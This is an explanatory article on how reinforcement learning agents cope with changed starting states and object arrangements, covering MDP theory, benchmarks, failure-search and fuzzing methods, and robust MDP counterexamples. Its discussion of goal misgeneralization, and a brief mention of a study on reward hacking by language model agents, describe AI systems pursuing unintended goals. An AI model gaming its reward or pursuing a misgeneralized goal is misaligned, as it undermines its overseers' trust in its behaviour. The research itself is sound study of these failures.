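# Robustness of reinforcement learning policies to changes in the starting state and the arrangement of objects

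## What does it mean to change an agent's starting situation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. The agent may be a video game character, a robot arm or a program that steers a car. It trains over many episodes, each of which begins from a starting state. For a robot arm, that state might include the arm's posture and the positions of cups and bowls on a table. If the training episodes all begin in much the same way, the agent may do well in them but fail when a bowl starts in a different place. Robustness to the starting state is the degree to which an agent maintains its performance when the starting state changes.

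Robust reinforcement learning methods train agents for a worst case, usually in physics, outside forces, the execution of actions or sensor readings. A change in where objects are when the episode begins is a different kind of problem, and describing the difference exactly requires a little formalism.

### A kitchen as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a distribution of starting states. One example is the simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll, Shah and colleagues built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks move around a kitchen laid out on a grid. They fetch onions from a dispenser, put three into a pot, wait 20 time steps, take out the soup with a dish and carry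 it to a serving counter, which earns 20 points. Onions and dishes never run out. Carroll and colleagues built the game to study cooperation between two players, while Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, used a single policy to control both cooks. Suppose that before the cooks start, someone has left an onion on a counter that is normally empty.

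A *state* is a complete description of the kitchen at one moment: where the cooks stand, which way they face, what they carry, what the pots contain, how long any soup has been cooking, and what lies on each counter. It is complete in the sense that, given the present state and the chosen action, knowing the past would not help predict the next state. Each cook's *actions* are four moves, waiting, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each state.

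The *transition kernel*, P, describes the kitchen's dynamics. It gives the probability of each possible next state, given a state s and an action a. For example, if a cook holding an onion faces a pot with two onions in it and interacts, the pot will then hold three. The *initial state distribution*, p₀, gives the probability that an episode starts in each state. In the standard kitchen every counter is bare at the start, so p₀ assigns zero probability to states with an onion on the counter.

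The *return* adds up the rewards of an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a soup served at step 50 contributes about 12.1 points and the same soup served at step 100 about 7.3. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of introductory notes, shows how the expected return of a policy π splits up by starting state:

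$$R(\pi,P)=\sum_{s} p_0(s)\,v^{\pi,P}(s)$$

Here v(s) is the expected return when the episode starts in s. The initial distribution only sets the weights on these values. The leftover onion therefore shifts weight from one starting state to another, without changing the kitchen's dynamics or the value of any state. Suppose a policy earns 300 points from bare counters and 20 points when the onion is there. If training always starts from bare counters, the training score will be 300, and the low return with the onion won't affect it unless the cooks happen to reach that state during an episode.

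### The agent's state and the state of its surroundings

For an agent with a body, Wang and Liu divide the state into the *agent state*, which describes the body, and the *environmental state*, which describes everything else that can vary. In the kitchen, the agent state includes the cooks' positions and directions and, on the most natural reading, whatever they hold. The environmental state includes the counters and the pots.

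A new starting situation can change either the agent's own state or the arrangement of its surroundings. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) calls both "initial-state distribution shift", but it is useful to test them separately. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) does this for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It builds on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, and has one test that changes the robot arm's initial pose and another that changes the layout of the objects. An arm that starts in an unusual pose has to find a new path to objects in their usual places, whereas it has to go to a new place if the object has moved.

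*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), another extension of the same tasks, divides an environment more finely, into its visual context, its set of objects and their initial spatial configuration. It treats the instruction and the test of success as separate from all three. An experimenter can then move a bowl while keeping the objects, lighting and task the same. The *arrangement* is that initial configuration, the positions of the objects when an episode starts. A *level* is the whole configuration of an environment, including walls, objects, goal and starting position. Two kitchens with the same floor plan and the same objects in different places on the counters are thus two levels that differ only in their arrangement.

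### Kinds of starting change

| Change | In the kitchen | On a robot's table | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pose | A cook begins at the other end of the room | The arm begins in an unusual posture | Agent state |
| Moved object | A dish lies one counter further along | The bowl stands 14 cm to one side | Environmental state |
| Swapped objects | An onion and a dish trade counters | The bowl and a bottle trade places | Environmental state |
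| Irrelevant object added | An onion lies on a counter nobody needs | An extra can stands near the bowl | Environmental state |
| Relocated goal | The serving counter is on the opposite wall | The plate for the carrot stands elsewhere | Environmental state, sometimes the reward too |

Moving an object and swapping objects are different tests. The released software of LIBERO-PRO contains both, according to the protocol notes in *RageVLA* (2026), a paper on training a robot model to withstand such changes. A graded shift moves only the object that the robot has to pick up, by 7, 14, 21, 28 or 35 cm along one axis of the table. In a swap, two to four objects exchange starting regions, and the distance depends on which objects trade places. A swap also puts another object where the target used to be, so a policy that has only memorised a location will grasp the wrong object, whereas after a shift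 it might close its gripper on nothing.

Whether an added object is irrelevant depends on how a competent agent would respond to it. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes by that standard. A new distractor is a purely visual change if an expert would act just as before, while clutter that forces the arm to move differently is also a behavioural change. The leftover onion can be either. In a far corner, it changes only what the agent sees. But in one of the layouts designed by Carroll and colleagues, cooks do better by passing onions across a counter than by carrying them around it, and an onion in the wrong spot takes up space they need.

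A relocated goal is the least tidy case. If the instruction is "put carrot on plate" and the plate has moved, the task is the same and only the start has changed. If the carrot must now go into the sink, the task itself is new, and Gao and colleagues class that as a change of instruction. In an MDP the matter turns on where the modeller records the goal. A goal position that forms part of the state is one more feature of the arrangement, while a goal position written into the reward function makes its relocation a change of reward. (The benchmark of Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, has a category of "semantic" shifts for moved goals and objects, which may alter dynamics and task feedback too.)

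### How a rearrangement differs from a sensor attack

Most research on attacks against trained agents has dealt with what the agent observes: the environment stays the same, but the policy receives a false description of it. In the usual formal version, given in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), an adversary shows the policy a substitute state within a numerical distance ε of the true state s. The policy acts on the substitute, but the next state follows from s. When an onion is left on the kitchen counter, by contrast, the environment itself has changed, and the policy's input records the onion correctly. Wang and Liu call such changes *environmental state perturbations* and give three features that set them apart.

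A change to the starting situation is semantic and is not bounded by a numerical norm. A norm measures the size of a change to a list of numbers, for instance by the largest change to any single entry. Suppose the policy's input has an entry for each kitchen tile that is 1 if an onion lies there and 0 if not. Adding an onion changes one entry from 0 to 1. An adversary limited to changes of ε = 0.01 per entry could not do this, but it could alter every entry by 0.01 and produce an input that corresponds to no kitchen. Wang and Liu therefore count changes a person would recognise. In their kitchen, one unit of change is putting an onion on a reachable empty counter, putting a dish on one, or putting any number of onions into an empty pot. The distance between two states is the smallest number of units that turns one into the other, so adding an onion to one counter and a dish to another gives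 a distance of two. Because the counters start empty, there is nothing to move or remove, so this kitchen tests the effect of added objects and provides little evidence about swaps.

The change happens once, before the first action. Wibowo and colleagues express this in terms of probabilities: the initial distribution produces a state only at the reset, whereas the observation mechanism, the dynamics and the reward mechanism operate at every step. In a game of 400 steps, a sensor adversary has 400 chances to interfere and can wait for a critical moment, while whoever left the onion had only one chance. The onion may still be in the way at step 300, but only because nobody has picked it up.

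The changed state is also reachable in the normal environment. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) defines a state as reachable if some sequence of actions from a training start has a nonzero chance of ending there. The state with the leftover onion is reachable because a cook could fetch an onion, set it down and walk back to the starting tile. No action changes the floor's colour, so a kitchen with a new floor colour is unreachable.

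This last condition excludes adding objects that the agent could not have introduced itself. A robot's table has no dispenser, so the arm could not have put an extra can there. The confounding objects that Fei and colleagues add would therefore fall outside Wang and Liu's definition, but moving a bowl that the arm could have pushed aside would fall within it. A reachable state may still be unfamiliar to the policy. For example, a policy that does not need to use a certain counter may never leave an onion there during training.

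### Two worst cases

Robust reinforcement learning replaces the expected return in one environment with the lowest return over a set of possibilities. Write J(π; P, sᵃ, sᵉ) for the expected return of policy π when the kernel is P and the episode starts with agent state sᵃ and environmental state sᵉ. With the subscript 0 for the normal start, the usual robust objective takes the minimum over dynamics:

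$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;J(\pi;\,P,\,s^a_0,\,s^e_0)$$

The set 𝒫 is the *uncertainty set*, and an MDP with this objective is a *robust MDP*. The uncertainty set might contain every kernel whose probabilities lie within some margin of those estimated from data. Grand-Clément presents the problem as a game. Before the run begins, one player picks a policy, and an adversary, traditionally called "Nature", picks the kernel that makes the return as low as possible. Nature might pick a kitchen where "interact" fails one time in ten, or where cooks slide a tile too far.

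Wang and Liu's objective keeps the normal kernel P₀ and takes the minimum over starting states:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\hat{s}^e:\;D(s^e_0,\hat{s}^e)\le\varepsilon}\;J(\pi;\,P_0,\,s^a_0,\,\hat{s}^e)$$

D is the count of unit changes, ε is now a budget for that count, and the minimum runs only over feasible arrangements.

An adversary over dynamics changes the rules at every step of the episode but not the starting state, while an adversary over starting states changes only what is on the counters. The agent can't see altered rules at the start, and learns only from experience that "interact" sometimes fails. Grand-Clément gives an example in which a policy with memory beats every policy without it, because the first transition shows which transition kernel is in effect. An altered arrangement is visible from the start if the policy's input covers the whole state, though the policy may have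 had no practice in using that information.

Whether a change affects the starting state or the transition kernel depends partly on how modellers define the state. Weltevrede and colleagues describe adding to the state a "context" that the environment draws at the start of an episode and then holds fixed. If the context includes the slipperiness of the floor, a slippery kitchen is formally just another starting state. The formulas above describe different problems as long as physical parameters belong to the kernel and object positions belong to the state, which is the usual convention.

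Robust reinforcement learning methods have mostly left out changes to the starting state. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives one general worst-case objective for the field, in which the uncertain quantity can be the state (in practice, the agent's observation of it), the action, the reward or the transitions. The initial state distribution is part of the survey's definition of an MDP but is not among these uncertain quantities.

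Robust training might still help. Pushes and slips throw an agent into states it would otherwise never visit, and practice at recovering from them could carry over to a rearranged room. It might equally teach the agent only to cope with slips. Does training against worst-case physics, forces, actions or sensor readings still protect the agent when the physics, actuators and sensors all work normally and only the objects were moved before the episode began?

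## How easily do ordinary agents fail when the start changes?

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't ensure that an agent can handle an unfamiliar start, though an agent that has learned the task in a general enough form may do so anyway. Experiments since 2017 suggest that agents often don't learn tasks this generally. Quite small changes can make a policy fail, although the damage varies a good deal with the algorithm and with what changes.

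### A new starting side in a gridworld

Wibowo and colleagues changed one component of an environment at a time, so the effect of a new start can be compared with the effects of other changes. Their environment is a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it sees only a square patch of cells around itself. It starts somewhere along the bottom side for 250 episodes, then on the right side for another 150, while the target and obstacles stay where they were. Training continues after the change, so the agent has a chance to recover.

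Wibowo and colleagues ran three standard algorithms, five times each. DQN (deep Q-network) uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action and learns from a store of past experience. A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjust the policy directly, using only recent experience. In separate runs, they offset the agent's view by one cell in each direction, made the obstacles move one cell per step, or changed the sizes of the rewards. The table shows the success rate shortly before each change and the average over the 150 episodes after it.

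| Success rate (%) | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 95.8 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| After: new starting side | 55.3 | 72.4 | 59.3 |
| After: offset view | 44.0 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| After: moving obstacles | 80.4 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| After: altered rewards | 74.7 | 62.6 | 67.9 |

Moving the start to a new side lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage points for DQN, 14 for PPO and 9 for A2C. Of the four changes tested, only the offset view hurt DQN more and only the moving obstacles hurt PPO more, while A2C was hurt least by the new start. DQN also failed to recover, with a success rate of 48% after 150 more episodes of training, compared with 81% for A2C. Each success rate is an average over the last 50 episodes, so one failure can lower it by at most 2 points. DQN's average over five runs fell by exactly 2 points in the first episode after the change, so all five runs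 must have failed that episode.

These figures don't establish a general ranking of changes, because there is no common scale for comparing a small offset of one cell with a large move to another side of the grid, and results varied widely between runs. Every changed run did worse than a run with no change. The offset view only seems to have helped PPO because PPO was still improving when the changes came.

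More importantly, this experiment moves the agent but not its surroundings. Wibowo and colleagues studied changed surroundings by reanalysing published results from CARLA, a driving simulator. Seven methods had each trained a policy to drive on highways using camera images. The policies were then tested, without further training, on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. Six lost more than 80% of their return. The seventh lost 58%, but it also had the lowest return on the highways. These percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the highway scores off published graphs. A new road network is also a much bigger change than a moved object, and narrow roads may be harder for any driver.

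### One filled line in Amidar

An older experiment by Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), reported in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made much smaller changes to the video game Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The player walks along the lines of a board, earns a reward the first time it covers each line segment, and loses if it touches any of five enemies. The game always begins the same way. Witty and colleagues rebuilt it so they could edit the board before play, and trained a version of DQN on the screen images until its reward levelled off, at around 50 million actions.

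Filling in one of the board's 88 line segments before the start cut the agent's reward to roughly a tenth of what it had been, even though the change puts the player, if anything, slightly closer to finishing the board.

Witty and colleagues went on to test five kinds of edit, choosing the details at random:

- removing between one and four enemies
- moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path
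- adding a line segment
- filling between one and four segments
- starting the player somewhere else

The last two edits did the most harm. The agent mostly stood still, and an enemy often caught it before it had covered a single segment. The network also predicted far more reward than the agent went on to earn. Episodes lasted longer when the agent took over partway through a game played by a person or another agent, or after 10 or 20 random actions of its own. Unusual positions thus caused less trouble than boards that normal play could not have produced. Wang and Liu's definition of an environmental state perturbation requires a reachable state, so it excludes these edits, and the result may overstate how fragile agents are to reachable changes.

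Extra training didn't help. Agents whose training ended before their reward levelled off did slightly better on the edited boards. Varying the starts helped most. An agent that began every training episode with 50 random actions earned nearly twice the standard agent's reward on those boards.

### When is the policy to blame?

A low score after a change doesn't prove that the policy lacks robustness. If an onion on a kitchen counter forces every pair of cooks to take a detour, the best achievable score might drop from 300 to 280, and a policy that scores 280 is still optimal. If crates wall off the pot, no policy can score at all. A search for the arrangement with the lowest return would pick the crates, where the score can't distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

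Witty and colleagues controlled for the added difficulty of edited starts by training a separate benchmark agent on each kind. If the benchmark agent does well, the edited game is playable and its difficulty doesn't explain the original agent's failure. Benchmark agents earned 94% of the original agent's normal reward with an added segment, 90% with a new player position, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a moved enemy. Extra difficulty therefore explains only a small part of the original agent's collapse on boards with filled segments.

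With enemies removed, however, the benchmark agent earned only 14%. Removing enemies is very unlikely to make the game harder, so that agent probably just trained badly. A benchmark agent gives only a lower bound on the achievable return, so a low score doesn't show that a higher one was impossible. In a small environment, a planning algorithm can compute the best possible return exactly, and the tester can then measure the policy's shortfall, called regret. The CARLA comparison has neither a benchmark agent nor a computed optimum, so there is no way to tell how much of the loss came from harder roads.

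### Lava and mazes

In the lava task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, the agent has to reach a goal on the far side of a lava lake, which it can cross by a bridge. The agent trains on one layout, but the test moves the bridge one cell up or down at random, so an agent that has memorised a route along the edge of the lava may step into it. An agent could pass by learning to recognise lava and avoid it wherever it is, or by taking a path that stays as far from the lava as the training layout allows.

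The task is now feasible. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models, including ones with 7 and 14 billion parameters, had strongly negative scores at first, so pretraining on text was not enough by itself. Reinforcement learning then steadily raised the training reward, and validation scores followed closely.

Agents without neural networks can be fragile in the same way. The Dyna-Q algorithm plans using a table of what each action has led to in each state. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that after a small change, such as a shifted obstacle, it often follows a suboptimal policy until many further training steps have corrected the table. In a gridworld where the table lists the agent's position but not the obstacle's, for example, a moved obstacle looks like a change in the dynamics,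 and the agent can discover it only by bumping into the obstacle.

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents trained on a wide range of layouts. The agents had to find a goal in computer-generated 3D mazes, seen from the first person, and on average performed about as well as people. The researchers then searched for maze structures that made the agents fail, and found some, including surprisingly simple ones, in which the agents never reached the goal. Other agents also failed in many of these mazes, including some agents with quite different network architectures. This suggests a shared cause, perhaps gaps in the training mazes, rather than a quirk of one network. However, the search changed the walls, so it produced new levels and not just new arrangements of objects.

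### Losing competence or pursuing the wrong goal

The Amidar agent that stood still had lost its competence, but an agent can also keep its skills and still fail when the start changes. The standard example, from Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), uses CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin is placed elsewhere in the test, the agent still avoids the enemies and runs to the right-hand end, often passing the coin on the way.

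This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations because that goal earned the same reward as the right one in training. Here, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned exactly the same reward in every training level. The levels varied in other ways, but this didn't help because the coin's position never changed. Langosco and colleagues found that more diverse training can reduce the problem.

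A tester can't distinguish the two kinds of failure by return alone, because an agent that falls into a pit and one that runs past the coin both miss the reward. The tester also has to look at what the agent did, for instance by recording how often it reached the place where the coin used to be. The difference matters for robust training because practice at recovering from pushes and slips might help an agent that gets stuck when the furniture moves, but it would only make an agent with the wrong goal better at reaching the wrong place.

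The goal an agent learns can depend on chance. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) followed up another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, in which agents in a maze had to choose between an object with the colour of the training goal and one with its shape. Most seemed to go by colour. The follow-up trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them over more than 10 million episodes. The agents had learned to detect the goal through an arbitrary colour channel of the image, and repeating the training with a different random seed could change their preference. Testing one agent therefore gives only weak evidence about how another agent trained the same way will behave.

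### How many random tests are enough?

The simplest way to look for failing starts is to draw arrangements at random and run the policy on each. This works well when failures are common. If a fraction p of arrangements cause failure, the probability that N independent tests all miss them is

$$(1-p)^N$$

A policy that fails in one arrangement out of a thousand has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing a thousand tests without a failure. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs about 3,000 tests, or about 3/p for a policy with failure rate p.

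In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing, with each episode starting from a random standing pose. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even 300,000 random tests, more episodes than the training took, would have about a 6.5% chance of missing every fall.

A robot that fails in one of every thousand test arrangements can fail much more often in use if the bad arrangements come up more often there than in the test. In a household that always leaves a pan in the one bad spot, the robot will fail every day.

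### Learning to predict failures

To find failures faster, Uesato and colleagues trained a second neural network to predict them. A good agent fails too rarely to provide examples, so they used records from the agent's training, when early versions failed often. The tester records how each training episode started, how far training had got and whether the agent failed. The second network learns from these records to estimate f(x), the probability of failure from a start x. To test the finished agent, the tester draws a batch of starts from the usual distribution, runs the agent only on the start with the highest estimate, and repeats this with new batches until the agent fails.

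For the median humanoid agent, finding a failure took 33 episodes instead of 110,000, and 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. In a driving simulator, where the starting condition was the shape of the track, it took 5 episodes instead of about 1,000. All of these starts came from the distribution the experimenters were already using to test the agents, but the failures were rare enough for ordinary testing to miss.

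The method assumes that the finished agent fails in situations similar to those in which its earlier versions failed. If a weakness appears only late in training, the predictor has few examples of it. A simpler method, rerunning the starts on which the agent had failed in training, found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle all of those starts but still failed on others.

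A search like this does not by itself show how common failures are, because it deliberately picks bad starts. Uesato and colleagues correct for that with *importance sampling*. The tester draws starts from the usual distribution but keeps each with probability √f(x), which favours dangerous ones. Weighting each failure in proportion to 1/√f(x) offsets this preference, so the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the true failure rate. In the driving simulator, this method took 750 episodes to estimate the rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing took 11,000. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

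### Fuzzing the starting state

A tester may have no training records, only the finished policy and a simulator. Software engineers often test programs by *fuzzing*, which means feeding them inputs that a tool has randomly altered and keeping the alterations that look promising. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, applied this to starting states. It needs no access to the inside of the policy, unlike the gradient-based search that Wang and Liu used in the kitchen. The procedure runs as follows:

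1. Draw a pool of starting states at random and run the policy from each.
2. Nudge each start slightly and measure how much the return changes. A large change suggests that the policy is fragile there.
3. Pick a start from the pool, favouring the fragile ones, and alter it at random. In the driving simulator, this shifts the vehicles' initial positions by small amounts.
4. Check that the altered start is valid, then run the policy from it.
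5. Record the start if the policy crashes. Otherwise, add it to the pool if it lowered the return or led to a sequence of states unlike any seen before.
6. Go back to step 3 until time runs out.

Pang and colleagues tested five models used for driving, aircraft collision avoidance, cooperative navigation and two-legged walking. They spent 12 hours on each and found 598 crashes in total. For one driving policy in CARLA, two hours of random sampling found one crash, and fuzzing then found 164.

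They also disturbed the same car's steering, forcing the wheel hard left or hard right at randomly chosen moments in each of 1,000 ten-second runs. The car never crashed when they did this in one frame out of a hundred, and it crashed in only 11.5% of runs when they did it in half of all frames. Yet the same policy could crash because of where the other cars were at the start. The comparison is uneven because the steering errors were random and the starts came from a search. But it suggests that a policy that is robust to disturbed actions may not be robust to changes in the starting arrangement.

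Pang and colleagues count a crash as a fault only if an optimal policy could have avoided it. To ensure this, they change the start only to states that the environment permits, and they use its own validity checks where these exist. That rules out many impossible starts, though a safe run from the same start would be stronger proof that the crash was avoidable.

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original code. In the cooperative navigation task, for example, the pool filled with the final states of earlier episodes, so many tests began where an episode had already ended. They rewrote the method and ran it on seven tasks with 5,000 tests each. Fuzzing found more failures than random testing in six of the seven. The search for new sequences of states in step 5, which Pang and colleagues had presented as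 a key feature, turned out to be unnecessary. A version without it always found at least as many failures, and 175% more in the collision avoidance task.

Lunar Lander, a game in which the policy has to land a spacecraft after a random initial push, was the exception among the seven tasks. The policy failed from only about 0.5% of starts, the lowest rate of any task. Mazouni and colleagues tested 4 million evenly spaced starts and found that the failures were clustered. This should have helped fuzzing, which searches near promising starts, but it still did no better than random testing.

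## Why does the starting state matter if an optimal policy works from anywhere?

Many of the policies described above failed from starting states they had rarely or never met in training. This looks odd because, by a basic theorem, any MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that earns the highest possible expected return from every starting state. Grand-Clément calls such a policy *uniformly optimal*. An agent that followed one would do as well as possible wherever the bowl started.

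The theorem guarantees that this policy exists, but not that training will find it. It also assumes that the policy observes the whole state, which a robot with one camera often can't do.

### Why one policy is enough

Write v\*(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$v^*(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v^*(s')\bigr)$$

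Here r(s,a,s′) is the reward for going from s to s′ with action a. The best return from s comes from the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The initial distribution p₀ does not appear anywhere in the equation. The proof that one policy achieves all these values has three steps:

1. Take any guess at the values and put it into the right-hand side to get a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most d at every state, the new guesses differ by at most γd, because only the future values differ and γ shrinks them. Repeating this brings all guesses together, so the equation has exactly one solution.
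2. In each state, pick an action that attains the maximum. The values of the resulting policy satisfy an equation of the same kind, with the chosen action in place of the maximum. That equation also has only one solution, which is v\*. The policy therefore earns v\*(s) from every s.
3. Now take any other policy, including one that uses memory or chance. If the agent follows it for one step from s and then collects v\* of the next state, the total is at most v\*(s), by the definition of the maximum. The same holds after any number of steps. As that number grows, discounting shrinks the final v\* term to nothing, so the other policy's own return can't exceed v\*(s).

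The argument works because a policy can choose its action separately in each state. For example, a cook's action when an onion is on the counter does not limit the cook's choices when the counter is bare. The policy therefore never has to accept a lower return from one starting state to get a higher return from another.

### Optimal on the training path, wrong off it

A policy that is optimal for the training starts need not be optimal from every state. In a small example from Grand-Clément's notes, every episode begins in state s₀, and the agent can take action 1 or action 2. Taking action 1 twice leads through s₁ to a goal that gives a reward, and taking action 2 twice leads through s₂ to the same goal. Switching to the other action in s₁ or s₂ leads to a dead end with no reward.

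An agent that always takes action 1 goes from s₀ to s₁ to the goal, which is optimal. It never visits s₂, where action 1 would take it to the dead end, so testing from s₀ can't reveal that it would fail there. If an episode begins in s₂, the agent earns nothing, although a single different choice would have earned the full reward.

Always taking action 2 is also optimal from s₀. But an agent that picks randomly between the two actions in every state ends up in the dead end half the time, so a mixture of two optimal policies can be bad. Mixtures of uniformly optimal policies are always uniformly optimal, because every action they use is a best action in the state where it is taken.

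The gap disappears if the initial distribution has *full support*, meaning that every state has a nonzero probability of being the start. The return is the sum of p₀(s)v(s) over all states, and v(s) can never exceed v\*(s). If v(s) is below v\*(s) in any state, no other state can make up for the loss, so a policy that maximizes the return must be optimal from every state.

Full support is hard to achieve in practice. Suppose a kitchen has 20 free counters, and each can be empty, hold an onion or hold a dish. That makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, arrangements, before counting where the cooks stand. A million training episodes can start in fewer than one in 3,000 of them. Even if the distribution gives every arrangement a positive probability, the agent will never start in most of them during training.

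Giving some states zero weight can also lead to a worse policy at the training start itself. One standard way to solve an MDP is to minimize a weighted sum of state values while keeping each value at least as large as the right-hand side of its Bellman equation. If all the weights are positive, the only solution is v\*. If the weights are p₀ and all episodes begin in s₀, the values of some other states can be too high without affecting the sum. Grand-Clément gives a case in which one such overestimate makes a poor action in s₀ look as good as the best one, although taking it earns 0.25 from s₀ instead of the optimal 0.5.

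### Does a worst case over dynamics change this?

In a robust MDP, a policy is uniformly optimal if it has the highest worst-case return for every initial distribution. Whether such a policy exists depends on how freely Nature, the imagined adversary, can choose the transition kernel.

An uncertainty set is *s-rectangular* if Nature's choice of transition probabilities in one state never restricts its choice in another. In symbols, the set is a product of separate sets for each state:

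$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_s$$

In an *sa-rectangular* set, Nature also chooses separately for each action within a state. Both s-rectangularity and sa-rectangularity are strong assumptions. Suppose the kitchen floor might be slippery. An s-rectangular set allows the same tile to be slippery when an onion lies on the far counter and dry when the counter is bare, because these are different states. A more realistic model would have one unknown slipperiness for the whole floor, which links all the states and makes the set non-rectangular.

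Grand-Clément's theorems also require the set to be *compact*, which here means it includes its own limits. Some require it to be *convex*, meaning it includes every mixture of its members.

| Uncertainty set | Is there one best policy for all starts? |
|---|---|
| Compact and sa-rectangular | Yes, and it needs neither memory nor chance |
| Compact, convex and s-rectangular | Yes, without memory, but it may have to choose actions at random |
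| Compact and s-rectangular, not convex | One policy is best among those without memory, but a policy with memory may do better |
| Compact and convex, not s-rectangular | Not for all rewards and discount factors |

The last row holds for any such set with at least two states and two actions. For each set, there are rewards and a discount factor for which no policy is uniformly optimal, even among policies with memory.

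### A five-state counterexample

Grand-Clément shows how this happens in an example with five states. Episodes begin in s₀ or s₁, and the other three states only determine the reward. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward counts. A single unknown number p, between 0 and 1, determines the transitions out of both starting states.

| Start | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Reward 1 with probability 1 − p, otherwise 0 | Reward −1 |
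| s₁ | Reward 0 | Reward 1 with probability p, otherwise −1 |

Let x be the probability that the policy takes action 1 in s₀, and y the probability that it takes action 1 in s₁.

If the episode always starts in s₀, the expected return is x(1 − p) − (1 − x). The worst case is p = 1, which gives x − 1, so the best choice is x = 1 and the guaranteed return is 0. If the episode always starts in s₁, the expected return is (1 − y)(2p − 1). The worst case is now p = 0, which gives y − 1, so the best choice is y = 1 and the guaranteed return is again 0.

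Now suppose that each start has probability ½. Raising x helps whatever p is, so x = 1 is still best, and the expected return is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1-p)+(1-y)(2p-1)\bigr]$$

This return is linear in p, so it is lowest at p = 0 or p = 1. It is y/2 at p = 0 and (1 − y)/2 at p = 1. The smaller of these is largest at y = ½, where the guaranteed return is ¼, compared with 0 at y = 1. No policy is therefore optimal both when the start is random and when it is certain to be s₁.

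Action 2 in s₁ is a gamble that gives a high reward when p is high, which is exactly when the reward in s₀ is low. It is a useful hedge only if the episode could have begun in s₀. Even after an episode begins in s₁, the probability that it could have begun in s₀ affects which policy is best, because Nature has to choose one p for both starts before the starting state is known. If Nature could choose p separately for each start, it would set p = 1 in s₀ and p = 0 in s₁. The hedge would then be worthless, and y = 1 would be best for every starting distribution.

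Giving every state a positive probability of being the starting state does not help here. The agent gets no reward from the other three states whatever it does, so the policy with y = ½ is still optimal for the random start. Its guaranteed return from s₁ is still −½, even though a guaranteed return of 0 was possible.

The conflict arises only when the starting state is random. Grand-Clément proves that, for any uncertainty set, some policy, possibly with memory, is optimal from every fixed starting state. The agent looks at the first state and follows the best policy for that start. In the example, this means taking action 1 in both states. The problem occurs when someone optimises a policy for random starts and then tests it from one particular start, as happens in a test with a moved object.

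Some non-rectangular sets avoid the problem if the rewards depend only on the state and the action. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, study sets in which every transition probability is a fixed mixture of a few uncertain factors, and Nature chooses each factor separately. They show that the best robust policy for such a set has the highest worst-case value in every state. In their simplest example, two states share one uncertain list of transition probabilities.

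Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain why such exceptions exist. In the cases they identify, the worst-case return of any policy without memory is the same as if Nature could choose separately in each state. The links between states therefore don't affect that return, so hedging gains nothing. The five-state example isn't one of these cases, because action 1 in s₀ gives a reward only if it leads to a particular next state.

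In the exact theory, a robust policy for a suitable rectangular set keeps its guarantee in every arrangement of the room. It may get less reward than an ordinary optimal policy when the dynamics are normal, but it is not especially vulnerable to moved objects. If robustly trained agents are, the cause must be linked uncertainty or the difference between an exact solution and a trained network.

### From exact solutions to trained networks

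Exact methods achieve their guarantee by working on every state. *Value iteration*, for example, applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to all states in each sweep. Suppose the resulting values are within δ of v\* in every state. Grand-Clément shows that a policy that picks the best action according to these values loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta$$

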